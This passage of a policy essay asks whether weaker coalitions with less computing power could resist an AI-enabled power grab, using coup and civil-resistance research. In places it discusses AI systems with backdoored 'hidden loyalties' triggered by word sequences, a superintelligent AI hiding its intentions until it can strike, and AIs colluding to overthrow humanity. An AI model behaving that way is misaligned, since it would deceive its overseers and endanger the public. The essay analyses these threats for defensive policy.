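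In this example the lead stays constant once both countries are growing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a case in which it keeps widening. A larger economy can also do more research, which makes its robots better and faster to build, so the growth rate itself rises with the size of the economy. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

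where Y₀ is an economy's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. If k is 0.01, an economy of size 2 at first grows by 2 per cent a year and one of size 1 by 1 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

In year 50 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so something must slow growth before then. The eventual size of the gap depends on when growth slows.

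Materials limit how fast robots can multiply. If the world's 5 million industrial robots doubled every week, there would be 5 billion after ten weeks. Assuming a modest half a tonne each, they would contain more metal than the world's steelworks produce in a year. To sustain that pace, mines, steelworks and power stations would also have to double every week. Robots that could make all their own parts except chips would still stop multiplying when the chips ran out. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* predicts that AI and robotics will transform production, but argues against the idea of humanoids building more humanoids because manufacturing depends on a far more complex system.

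Forecasts of how long this would take differ widely. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median estimate of 50 years and a less than 10 per cent chance of it happening within 20. In his reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, Lee found that physical projects always took longer than expected because they needed so much capital and practical work. But people designed those machines, and Cotra is thinking of a time when AI does the designing.

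Regulation could slow growth further. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists regulation and production bottlenecks among nine counterarguments to the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. A government that can override planning laws and citizens' objections would face less delay, which may be one reason Davidson and MacAskill think authoritarian states could have an advantage.

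Trade and copying matter more to the weaker side than any of these limits. Forethought points out that countries which trade with each other grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it if those countries kept trading among themselves. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and the United States and its allies together already have that. A leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Forethought thinks would take a large, coordinated government effort.

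Forethought expects a lot of copying by default, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads. In its example, workers in Germany follow instructions from American AI to make robots with German machines, so the new robots are in Germany. If several AI companies compete for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains. Open weights would strengthen the owners' position, because they could run the model themselves and pay only for computing. Someone who wanted the lead to compound would therefore have good reason to keep the best models closed.

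### What a model cannot know without the records

Robots are scarce for everyone, but data can give one holder of a model an advantage over another holder of the same model, even in tasks that need no physical work. The advantage comes from private records, user feedback and live data such as camera footage, payments and phone locations. Public text gives neither holder an advantage, because whatever the model learned from it is already in the weights.

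Suppose two common drugs, taken together, raise the yearly risk of kidney failure from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000. A national health service and the company with a million chips both use the same open model to check whether the combination is safe. From published research, the model can establish only that harm is possible. The health service then lets it search the records of 40,000 patients who took both drugs for a year. The search finds 20 cases of kidney failure, where 10 would be normal. Chance alone would produce 20 or more cases only about once in 290 times. The company could run 6.25 million copies of the model and still not find the answer, because neither the model nor any data the company can access contains it.

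One hospital with 2,000 such patients would expect a single case, from which it could learn almost nothing. Twenty hospitals could add up their cases and get the same answer as the health service. They would need to share only the totals, so no patient's record would leave its hospital, and each could run its own search on a modest server.

Direct measurements of what private data adds are rare. Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56 per cent of the trials when their model had been trained on the company's own dataset of human behaviour, and 9 per cent when it had not. The result comes from the company that owns the data, and it doesn't show how well public videos would have worked instead. Public text also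 covers physical skills badly, so a language model that already writes good contracts would probably gain less from a law firm's archive.

Brookfield, a property company with over 100,000 homes, helped Figure build such a dataset, according to Figure's *Project Go-Big*. A tenants' association could hardly make the same arrangement, but people can also collect physical data from scratch. The investment firm a16z reports that the company Generalist trained a robot model on more than half a million hours of activity, mostly recorded by cheap devices that people wore while doing everyday tasks. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, half a million hours would cost $10 million, and 1,000 people could record them in about three months.

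Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that recordings of people improved a robot model only after the model had been trained on enough varied data from robots. A small holder without such a model might therefore get no benefit from filming its own staff. If somebody published the weights of a well-trained robot model, the same films could become useful.

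Synthetic (computer-generated) data can replace some real data. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and movement that was trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once, and then moved directly to real robots. The controller still learned from over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. Simulation works here because engineers know the laws of motion well enough to program them, so the virtual robot falls over when a real one would. Likewise, a model can learn from proofs it invents, because a program can check which ones are right. The two drugs have no such check. A model could invent 40,000 patients, but their kidneys would fail at whatever rate the model had assumed.

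Synthetic data therefore narrows the gap in physical skills, mathematics and programming, though generating a lot of it takes chips. It is little help to anyone who lacks facts about particular people, firms or machines.

Open weights make it easier for a small holder to keep its user feedback, which Azoulay and colleagues count among the assets that protect established firms. When Airbnb runs Qwen on its own servers, it can record which replies satisfied its guests without sharing that record with the model's developer. The developer of a popular closed model may learn from millions of customers at once, depending on what its contracts allow.

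Live feeds are the most exclusive kind of data. Once someone leaks a company's accounts, any newspaper can copy them as easily as it copies model weights. But a copy of last week's phone locations doesn't show where protesters are now, which the police may be watching live. Continuous access usually requires owning the sensors or having the legal power to demand the data, and a newspaper with a better model would still have neither.

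### How money becomes computing power

Capital can buy chips, robots, engineers and some data, but not immediately. Debt can pay for computing that a company could not afford from its own income, as Anthropic's expansion shows. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan.

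The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Lenders committed the money to a separate company, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans, and the lenders can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying. Another $15.2 billion went to five projects building data centres for Anthropic. Lenders were more willing because Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support for the rent on the data centres. Both suppliers earn more when Anthropic uses more TPUs.

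The delay comes from delivering the equipment. The lenders release the chip money as the equipment arrives, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Anthropic also needed several developers that already controlled sites with large power connections and permits. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading laboratories, but The Information, introducing a discussion with executives from three smaller cloud companies, calls capital the main bottleneck. Both could be right, since lenders may be much less willing to fund a company without backing from Broadcom or Google.

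A small borrower would find it harder to get a loan at all than to pay a higher interest rate. The $24 billion of chip debt in the largest group of loans, which Broadcom supports, pays 5.75 per cent, and the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5 per cent. On a $1 billion loan repaid in equal instalments over five years, the higher rate would raise annual payments from about $236 million to $254 million, an increase of 8 per cent that a small borrower could manage. But lenders may want a guarantee, and Google would be unlikely to guarantee a data centre meant to restrain it.

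Governments with good credit don't need such a guarantee. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion, so twenty states could pay for a one-gigawatt site with $2.5 billion each. The site would hold very roughly 700,000 H100e, about 40 per cent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But if it took two years to build and OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold again in that time, the site would open with just over 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute. Newer chips would raise that share somewhat. The states would do better to start renting chips immediately, while they build, if they could find any to rent.

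### What a weaker coalition can get and what it already has

Which asset is hardest to obtain depends on who is in the coalition. States can tax and borrow, and they already hold health, tax and company records. For them the hardest is probably the factories and suppliers that make robots and their parts. They could buy humanoids today, but they would then depend almost entirely on Chinese makers for spare parts and updates. Building an alternative would take years, however much money they had. Newspapers, universities and charities have less capital, but a donor or a government could provide it. They would probably find it harder to get live data on what a powerful state or company is doing, because nobody is likely to share it with them.

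Some countries with little of the world's AI compute are already strong in industry. In November, IFR (2026) reported 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea, 873 in Singapore and 469 in Germany, against a world average of 152. These countries may not need many chips to use an open model in their factories. A state with 10,000 H100e could run about 500,000 copies of DeepSeek-V3, at least 20 for each robot that German factories installed in 2025. A rival with 100 times as many copies would get little more out of the same number of robots.

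Owning land can also give a small company bargaining power. The developer TeraWulf had a site at Lake Mariner that Anthropic could use, and one of Anthropic's data centres is there. But TeraWulf also gave Google rights to buy its shares in exchange for supporting the project. TeraWulf's bargaining position was strongest before it signed, because its project companies now owe $3.2 billion and need the rent from leases of at least ten years to repay it.

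Local and national governments keep some power after the contracts are signed. They can refuse a permit for the next building, and a court can order a company to hand over records that computing power alone could not reveal. A small state can do this to a very large company that has staff, customers or property within its borders. It has much less power over a company with none of these there, and a company whose chips also run other services can threaten to withdraw those services.

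## Whether stopping a power grab requires equal computing power

Anyone trying to seize a state illegally has always needed a lot of help. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a group of German officers took Berlin with a few thousand troops while the regular army stood aside. Kapp gave up after four days in which workers held a general strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and central bank officials refused to give him money.

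In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into the systems it sells, so that military robots pass every test and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they were strong enough to take over.

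They recommend that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, as one protection alongside rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and governments buying critical systems from more than one supplier. Sharing works most directly against exclusive access, because insiders lose their monopoly on expert planning and hacking if the legislature and rival companies have equally good AI. It does much less against a president who already commands a robot army, because a copy of the model doesn't give the opposition any robots. Publishing weights is also only partial sharing, since it doesn't provide the chips.

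### What 1 per cent of the computing power can do

Suppose an aggressor has as much computing power as Epoch estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and the defenders have the same weights but only 1 per cent as much computing power, or 17,430 H100e. At 50 copies per chip, the defenders can run about 870,000 copies of the model. That may be plenty for a task of fixed size, but far too few for one that grows with the aggressor's effort.

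Defenders with far less computing power have almost no chance of winning a long contest. Under Tullock's formula with m = 1, they win a single round about 1 per cent of the time. If they have to win two rounds out of three, their chance falls to 0.03 per cent. They need close to equal computing power unless a draw is enough for them.

The defenders also could not match the aggressor's research. Forethought's assumptions imply that such a gap would make the aggressor's research 16 times faster, so the defenders would need 16 years to do what the aggressor does in one. They can avoid this only if someone keeps publishing the results, and an aggressor can stop publishing.

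Detecting a plot is more promising, because much of the work is reading. Suppose a government employs 2 million people who each produce 10,000 tokens of official messages and logs a day, for a total of 20 billion tokens. Both of the starting figures are invented. DeepSeek's service took in about 340 million tokens per chip per day in February 2025, so about 60 chips could read everything. Even if new records took ten times as long to process, the defenders would need only about 600 of their 17,430 chips.

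The argument fails if the defenders can't get the records. When the plotters' helpers are AI systems inside one company's data centre, that company may hold the only logs. False alarms are also a problem, since a model that wrongly flags one official in 100 would flag 20,000 innocent people. A system that reads every official's messages would also be very useful to someone planning a power grab, so the people who run it need to be monitored too.

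Auditing a model can be easier than auditing people. The aggressor may run 87 million copies, but if they all use the same weights, an auditor only has to examine those weights once. However, the auditor has to know that these are the weights actually running, and needs a method that works. Suppose a hidden loyalty becomes active only when the model reads a particular sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10^47 such sequences, too many to try even with as many chips as the aggressor. The auditor would need some way to recognise the loyalty from the weights.

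A newspaper with proof of a plot can inform the public with very little computing power. The aggressor can reply with 100 times as many false stories, and someone who picked stories at random would almost never see the true one. But readers who know which newspapers or judges they trust don't pick at random. A digital signature, which shows who issued a message, takes almost no computing power to produce. This defense fails if the aggressor controls the channels that carry the message, or has already persuaded people to trust nobody.

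To counter the second danger, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people have AI that runs on their own devices and serves their interests. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from a slightly weaker AI. He gives the example of a Taiwanese app that runs on the user's phone and checks messages for suspicious links and rumours. He concedes that getting everyone to use such tools would be very hard, but thinks it may be enough at first to equip politicians, civil servants and key programmers.

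Keeping essential services running is another fixed job. A hospital has the same number of scans to read whether its attacker has a thousand chips or a million, and one server may be enough to read them. But the hospital must also keep intruders out. In the cyber example, a small defender could do this when it had enough computing power to find every flaw, but it usually lost when the flaws were somewhat harder to find. Even if the hospital keeps intruders out, a power cut could stop the server.

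Finally, defenders can make an attempt too risky to be worthwhile. Suppose complete control is worth 100 to the aggressor, its present position is worth 80, and failure would leave it with nothing. It gains from an attempt only if it thinks its chance of success is above 80 per cent, so the defenders can deter it with just over a 20 per cent chance of stopping the attempt. Buterin similarly argues that a high probability of even partial failure might deter an AI that already has a powerful position from attacking.

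His main example is a biological attack. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. If each person with measles would otherwise infect 15 others, the average would fall to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. Defenders don't have to think faster than the virus's designer for filters and lamps to work, though the designer could look for a virus that spreads more easily.

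Deterrence is weakest against someone with little to lose. A president who expects to go to prison after the next election may value the present position at 5 instead of 80, and so would gain from an attempt with a 6 per cent chance of success.

### When the bad actor has more chips

In a July 2024 essay defending open models, Mark Zuckerberg argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute", as TIME reported. He made the argument again in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which predicts that defenders will get significantly more intelligence from the same models because they will have more compute.

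This argument, the scale view, is reassuring when the bad actor is a criminal gang with one server, but the bigger side could also be the bad actor. If having more chips lets an honest ministry restrain a gang, it also lets a dishonest ministry restrain its critics. The laboratory could likewise restrain the ministry, since it has 174 times as many chips. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME that not all large actors are benevolent. He expected the most authoritarian states to use open models to entrench their power.

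Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, disputed Zuckerberg's premise. He told TIME that an attacker has to get lucky only once while a defender has to get lucky every time, so a small group might do terrible damage despite a richer opponent. If he is right about some kinds of attack, the premise is wrong for those attacks, and having more chips doesn't guarantee protection against gangs, either. That leaves open whether a small defender could sometimes stop a large institution.

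Zuckerberg's 2026 essay discusses government tyranny. He wants individuals to hold the balance of power, and promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a user's agent is doing. But he also writes that society must always give more power and resources to those who keep bad actors in check, and he proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of their strongest models before release. This would help the government repair critical systems early, but it would also give a few officials the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, unless a court or legislature received the models at the same time.

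Unequal wealth creates a similar problem. Zuckerberg concludes that courts would become fairer if everyone had a superintelligent lawyer. But Meta would offer free versions and auction extra compute, so a company could buy 100 times as much compute for its lawyer as a tenant could. If the side that files the most motions usually wins, the free lawyer would not help the tenant much.

The best reply to the reversed argument is that there are many large holders of computing power. Zuckerberg makes this reply when he hopes that several leading laboratories with different values would check one another. Epoch's estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025 give a rough idea of how well this could work. The last column applies Tullock's formula with m = 1 and assumes that all the other developers act together.

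| Aggressor | Aggressor's compute (H100e) | The others' compute (H100e) | The others' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer | 1.7 million | 4.4 million | 72% |
| Two largest | 3.3 million | 2.8 million | 46% |
| Three largest | 4.5 million | 1.6 million | 26% |
| All five, under one government's control | 6.1 million | none | none |

Computing power is balanced fairly well against a power grab by one company, but that balance disappears if a government takes over all five. Rivals in other countries could still resist, though Heim estimates that China has only about a tenth of America's AI compute. The large holders of compute might also prefer making a deal to opposing each other. In an online discussion of Buterin's essay, Finnveden argued that several AIs with bad goals would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Companies could cooperate on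 a smaller scale by splitting a market instead of competing for each other's customers.

A sudden technical lead could also upset the balance. Zuckerberg worries that an AI that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. If its owner kept the method secret, the owner would need just under 1 per cent of the world's computing power to match everyone else combined. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers, already had about 4 to 5 per cent of the chips in operation. Publishing the improvement would restore the balance, which is a strong argument for openness, but the owner would have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

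Meta says that companies committed to empowering people should build enough computing power to stay competitive and devote most of it to users' goals. But those companies would still control the chips and could later change how they are used. Meta has also given its board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, which is a check on Zuckerberg that doesn't require chips. But he controls the company, so the board may not be able to resist him for long.

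### Why coups are not simply battles

Coups have often worked differently from the table, which treats a power struggle as a contest of resources. *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants.

Singh concluded that a coup is best understood as a coordination game, in which people want to do what they expect others to do, rather than as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers can hardly tell who is winning, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Plotters therefore try to convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this bluff "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook.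 Coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often.

Opinion polls may not predict how people will react to a coup. The reviewer in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* admits wrongly expecting earlier attitudes to military rule to predict support for a later coup, and cites Mali as an instructive case.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model shows how much can depend on one decision. In a coup involving 100 army units, the first might rebel alone, the second when it sees one unit rebelling, the third when it sees two, and so on until all 100 have joined. If a broadcast makes the second unit slightly more cautious, so that it waits to see two others rebel, the coup stops with the first unit.

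Something like this happened in Spain in February 1981. Armed officers held the parliament, and a general had sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Soon after one in the morning, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and told the armed forces to defend the constitution. Most units stayed loyal and the coup collapsed. Defenders with good AI might spot the bluff sooner and show officers which units had really moved. How much computing power the defenders had would matter much less than whether the officers believed them.

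Real armies are not as delicately balanced as the 100 units in the model. The aggressor could also exploit the same dynamic by using AI to fake the king's broadcast. If both sides can produce perfect fakes, officers need to have agreed beforehand on a way to verify orders.

Lawfare, citing Singh's earlier dissertation, reports that most countries had at least one coup attempt in the period, including 80 per cent of those in sub-Saharan Africa and 67 per cent of those in Latin America. The evidence therefore covers many kinds of state, but all of their armies needed human soldiers to fight.

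Machines could change the result of a coup long before they replaced the whole army. In the earlier example, the coup stopped at one unit. If machines that obey any order from the plotter replace the most reluctant of the 100 units, two units rebel at the start. The cautious unit sees two and joins, and the coup spreads through all the others without the machines having to defeat anyone. A machine unit that reliably refused illegal orders could have the opposite effect, so the rules and audits in *AI-Enabled Coups* could matter even when most soldiers are human.

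### Civil resistance without soldiers or clerks

Civilians have defeated governments that had far more weapons. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, 2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Fifty-three per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns were also larger, with about 200,000 members on average, compared with 50,000 for the violent ones. Large crowds can stop an economy, and soldiers are less willing to shoot at people who might include their relatives.

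Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. In a country of 50 million, that is 1.75 million people. The finding became known as the 3.5 per cent rule, but Chenoweth has since described exceptions and warned against treating it as a law. The uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though about 6 per cent of the population took part. The protesters had few relatives among the forces facing them, because the security forces included many foreign recruits and Saudi troops arrived to support the government. That makes Bahrain one of the closest historical parallels to facing an army of machines.

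Critics doubt how much of the difference comes from nonviolence, since organisers may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley showed in 2018 that in many campaigns counted as nonviolent, people had rioted or thrown stones or petrol bombs. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the data left out relevant campaigns and treated unarmed violence as peaceful protest. These objections weaken the case for strict nonviolence more than the case for large numbers of participants.

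Revolutions have also succeeded less often in recent years. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones. Governments had become better at dividing movements and tracking them online. Cheap inference would let a government read far more messages than its police can. It would help organisers too, but they also need privacy, which extra copies of a model don't provide.

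Strikes would lose much of their force if machines did the work, and with automated policing there would be no officers to change sides. Officials may be replaced first, because software already handles much office work. The bank clerks who refused Kapp's orders would be easier to replace today than his soldiers. A payment system that accepted orders from anyone with the right password would have sent him the money. Governments can keep some of the old protection by requiring several people from different institutions to approve such orders.

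Even a highly automated aggressor would need people for some time to repair the robots, replace failed chips and bring fuel to the power stations. A strike by a few thousand of these technicians could do more damage than a march by a million people whose work the aggressor no longer needs. But the technicians would be much easier to bribe or guard.

### The dispute over a balance of power

Buterin wrote his essay in response to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, a superhuman AI gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI's abilities grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He thinks defence is unrealistic mainly when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He is therefore wary of hostility to open models and of plans to help one well-meaning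 developer win. He does not conclude that publishing the results justifies speeding up frontier research, and he supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware to slow it down.

Buterin sets three conditions for a successful defence. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and not all of them can answer to the aggressor. The aggressor must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist. These conditions require the defenders to be independent more than they require them to have as many chips as the aggressor. If every police force rents the same company's AI, as he fears, none of them is independent, however much compute they have between them.

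Open weights help meet the first condition, since a city can run its own system. But if all the cities download the same model, they share its faults. A hidden loyalty in a popular open model could disable all their systems on the same day. Defenders would be safer with several models from different developers, even if some were slightly worse.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with Buterin that hostility to open source becomes riskier, and that one dominant AI should not be the only plan. He disagreed about how close other AIs would be to the leader. He expected power to be too concentrated by then, and feared that defenders six months behind would lose because the stronger AI would think of a strategy they had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI.

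Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years. That answer is good if the aggressor has to build factories and robot armies first, but weaker if the aggressor can take over ministries, networks and data centres that already exist. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about half past ten at night. Soldiers reached the parliament, some members climbed fences to get in, and 190 members voted to overturn the order at about one in the morning. Yoon gave way about three and a half hours later, so a defender six hours behind would have missed the whole event.

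### A check has to work in time

Defenders may see a warning and still not act. In his exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that employees of an AI company would struggle to tell a harmful system from one that merely behaved a little differently than they wanted. Some would conclude that it was dangerous, but too few to get it shut down. Davidson suggested a test in which human experts and the AI would separately list the 50 most promising defensive projects. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be grounds for suspicion. The test needs hardly any compute, but he doubted that a company would make the effort.

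Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, raised a more general doubt in the same discussion. If defensive AI tends to stay ahead of harmful AI, he asked, why had nobody already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged? Some people are trying to prepare defences. 80,000 Hours describes a programme that pays would-be founders of defensive technology companies a stipend for 12 weeks, with an option to invest $250,000, a tiny sum beside what the leading laboratories spend.

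Alexander thinks the public usually refuses to prepare for a disaster but reacts strongly to the first small one. In Astral Codex Ten, he is willing to wait to see whether criminals misuse open models, because he expects the government to act after the first serious attacks. He would not wait with a superintelligent AI, because it would hide its intentions until it could win with one sudden strike. A careful human plotter would also try to avoid giving a small warning first.

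The tools that require the least computing power from defenders work only while other people control what the aggressor needs. Cloud companies could stop OpenAI or Anthropic by withdrawing the chips those labs rent, and a grid operator could disconnect a data centre. A judge needs no chips to order either step, which supports Amodei's case for relying on institutions. But someone has to carry out the order, and the aggressor must not have replacement chips or power ready. Meta says it builds its own power generation wherever it invests in data centres, which could leave the grid operator with less to switch off.

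Defenders have the same weakness. Their 17,430 chips need about 24 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per H100e. If the chips are in one building, an aggressor who controls the local grid can turn them all off at once. They would be much harder to stop if they were spread over about 2,200 servers in hospitals, universities, courts and newspapers. Each server needs about 11 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply for roughly 75 litres of fuel a day. Defenders could not win a long contest with these servers, which would be slow to work together if the aggressor also cut the networks. But the servers could keep checking records and running essential services for a few days if their owners had already downloaded the model, copied the records and filled the generator's fuel tank.
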